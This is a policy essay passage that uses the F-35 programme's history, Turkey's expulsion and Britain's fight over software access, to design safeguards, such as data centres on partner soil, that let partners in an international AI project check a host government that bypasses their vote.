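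Turkey lost its influence over the F-35 programme before it lost its membership. In June 2019 the Pentagon excluded it from the partners' annual meeting and said that planned changes to the programme's governing documents would go ahead without it. The first Russian S-400 shipment reached Turkey on 12 July, and the United States announced Turkey's removal five days later. The other eight partners stayed, and by 2021 they were working under a revised agreement that left Turkey out.

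Turkey supplied parts that the F-35 programme needed. *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) puts its share at 6–7% of the industrial work, with more than 900 components. The Pentagon found other suppliers, at an estimated cost in 2019 of $500 million to $600 million, but it did not largely phase out Turkish contracts until 2022, so Turkish companies kept supplying the programme after it had expelled their government. Stopping at once would have hurt the programme more, but the companies would also have lost the remaining work and any chance of an early return.

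On 1 December 2026, President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s and would get F-35s. The State Department told Newdick's publication that the American position had not changed. Congress has forbidden the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has S-400s, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would have to verify that the missiles were gone. Two days after Trump's statement, neither government had announced a buyer or a timetable.

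Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye* reports that Turkey also wants to rejoin the programme and receive its original 100 aircraft on the original terms. A sale alone would not restore its seat or its production work. Turkey says that it met its obligations and that its suspension broke the rules, according to Dnews' *Η πρώτη αντίδραση Ερντογάν στις δηλώσεις Τραμπ για τα F-35*. Turkey could not take this claim to a neutral tribunal, because the partners' agreement left disputes to consultation between governments.

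Britain had an earlier dispute with Washington over the software of the F-35, even though it was the only top-tier partner and contributed about $2 billion to development. It wanted enough access to maintain and upgrade its aircraft without asking the Americans each time. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told US senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft without it. Turner argued similarly in his speech that May that British forces had to be able to modify their equipment to meet urgent needs.

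Later that month President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the F-35 independently. Britain signed the production agreement in December. But in 2009 an American official told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code. Britain instead got a share in a laboratory at an air base in Florida, where its own staff could program the data the aircraft uses to recognise threats.

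Britain was able to win a promise by threatening to walk away because it hadn't yet signed, but the promise was vague enough for the Americans to decide what it meant. Before signing, a partner in an AI project should name exactly what it wants, such as the full test logs and its own access to the model before each internal deployment.

An agreement can make expulsion harder by listing the permitted grounds, requiring a neutral panel to check the facts, requiring the other partners' consent, and letting the accused member keep its access in the meantime. Washington had a serious reason to remove Turkey, and a fair panel might have agreed. A host determined to expel a partner could ignore the panel, so the partner would depend on the others to object, which they did not do in Turkey's case.

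### Using the safeguards together

| Route | Real case | Main countermeasure | Against a determined host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | BAE's special security agreement | A fixed list of documents, and no approval without them | Makes the breach visible but doesn't reveal the secret |
| Moving the decision | Aid to the Contras; Kosovo | Authority defined by activity and computing power | Useful for training, weak for uses of a finished model |
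| Informal control | American influence at the IMF | Written reasons and independent arbitrators | Makes control slower and more embarrassing |
| Short notice and long papers | The 1995 loan to Mexico | Minimum notice, shared experts, and "no" as the default | Fails if the host can declare an emergency |
| A later law | South African Airways' landing rights | Partners' obligations lapse too | Can't prevent the law, but allows a prepared response |
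| Expulsion | Turkey and the F-35 | A neutral panel, and support from other partners | Depends on whether the others act |

No countermeasure in the table can physically stop a determined host. Most make a breach obvious, so partners also need a response that the host would want to avoid. Kill switches and split weights might help, but the host's control of its own machines weakens both. Five other safeguards could support each other.

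The partners could act as a bloc. In Forethought's Intelsat plan, any four partners can block a major decision, but the host could offer one of them a better deal or expel the most troublesome. The partners could sign a separate agreement to stop cooperating if the host suspended any one of them. The agreement would need an exception for a partner that had really leaked secrets, or the others would hesitate to sign.

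Partners could also send their own engineers to work inside the project. Engineers who help to run tests would understand the board papers and might notice preparations for an undeclared run. But the host's security service could remove them in a morning by withdrawing their passes. The agreement should treat their removal as a breach unless the host admits replacements within a few days.

Fixed dates for reports would make it clear when the host has failed to report. If the host must send the project's computing records and a list of its training runs on the tenth of every month, a missing report is a breach whatever the explanation, and partners wouldn't need to prove that the host was hiding anything. But the agreement has to specify the contents closely, because a host could send a report on time that left out everything important.

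Partners could arrange for supplies to stop automatically after a breach, so that no cabinet has to make a difficult decision while the host is threatening its country. For example, they could grant export licences for only a month at a time and renew them when the host's report arrives. Among the plan's founders, South Korea might be able to put pressure on the host fastest, because its companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. A Dutch ban on lithography machines would take much longer to have an effect, because existing machines would keep printing chips. The United States could also retaliate, for example by withholding the light sources that ASML makes in California for its most advanced machines.

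Another weakness of supply stops is that chips already in the host's data centres keep working. A host that expected a stop could stockpile chips first. Partners could check delivery records for stockpiling and limit each month's shipments to roughly what the project needed.

Partners can respond fastest by using project assets on their own soil. Forethought's plan puts half of the project's computing power in partner countries, where local police control access to the buildings and local companies supply the electricity. A partner could refuse to run a job that it wasn't allowed to inspect. The host would worry that a partner could misuse this control or copy the model weights, and would probably try to keep its most sensitive work at home.

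### A month-long emergency

Suppose the host's president announces on day 1 that a rival is close to AGI and that the project must start a large training run immediately. He classifies the run, withdraws the foreign engineers' passes and invites the board to meet on day 21. The run will take 20 days if it uses all the project's computers, so it will end before the board meets. Half the computers are in partner countries, and the agreement contains all five safeguards.

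A safeguard works in time only if noticing the breach, deciding what to do and making the response effective together take less time than the run.

| Safeguard | When partners notice | When they can respond | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own engineers | Day 1, or earlier if they saw the preparations | Day 1, by warning their governments | None directly |
| Voting as a bloc | Day 1 | Day 3, if any three partners can call a meeting; otherwise day 21 | None if the host ignores the vote |
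| Monthly report | Day 10, when it fails to arrive | Day 13, after three days' grace | None directly |
| Automatic supply stop | Day 3 if a vote triggers it, or day 13 if the missing report does | The same day | None, since the chips are already in place |
| Data centres on partner soil | Day 1, when the host asks them to run a secret job | Day 1 | Takes about 40 days instead of 20 |

Only the data centres would affect the run in time. If the partners refused to take part, the host would have to use the American half alone, and the run would be half finished when the board met on day 21. On day 30 it would still need ten more days. The board would still have something to decide, and the host would have lost much of the speed it gave as its reason for skipping the vote.

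The slower safeguards would still be useful. The partners would know from the engineers' warning what they were refusing. A vote on day 3 would make it harder for the host to claim that its partners had agreed. The supply stop would matter more if the host then wanted to use the model for months of AI research, since that would probably require many new chips.

A small change to the scenario would remove the partners' advantage. If better training methods halved the computing power the run needed, the American half could finish it in 20 days without help, and all five safeguards would come too late to prevent it. The same would happen if the host quietly built more data centres at home or chose to train a somewhat smaller model. The partners would therefore need to review the division of computing power often, perhaps each time the project planned a larger model, rather than wait until they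 suspected something.

The partners should also allow for a real emergency, because a host that faced one would break a rule that left it no lawful way to act. The agreement could let the host start a run without a vote, provided it told each partner's cleared representative within 24 hours and let the engineers stay. The permission would lapse after ten days unless six of the nine founders extended it, and nobody could use the resulting model until the board had seen the test results. In the scenario, the host could then have used every computer from day 1, and the board would have voted when the run was half finished. A host that wanted only speed would do better under this clause than by breaking the agreement, so partners would have good reason to suspect a host that refused to use it.
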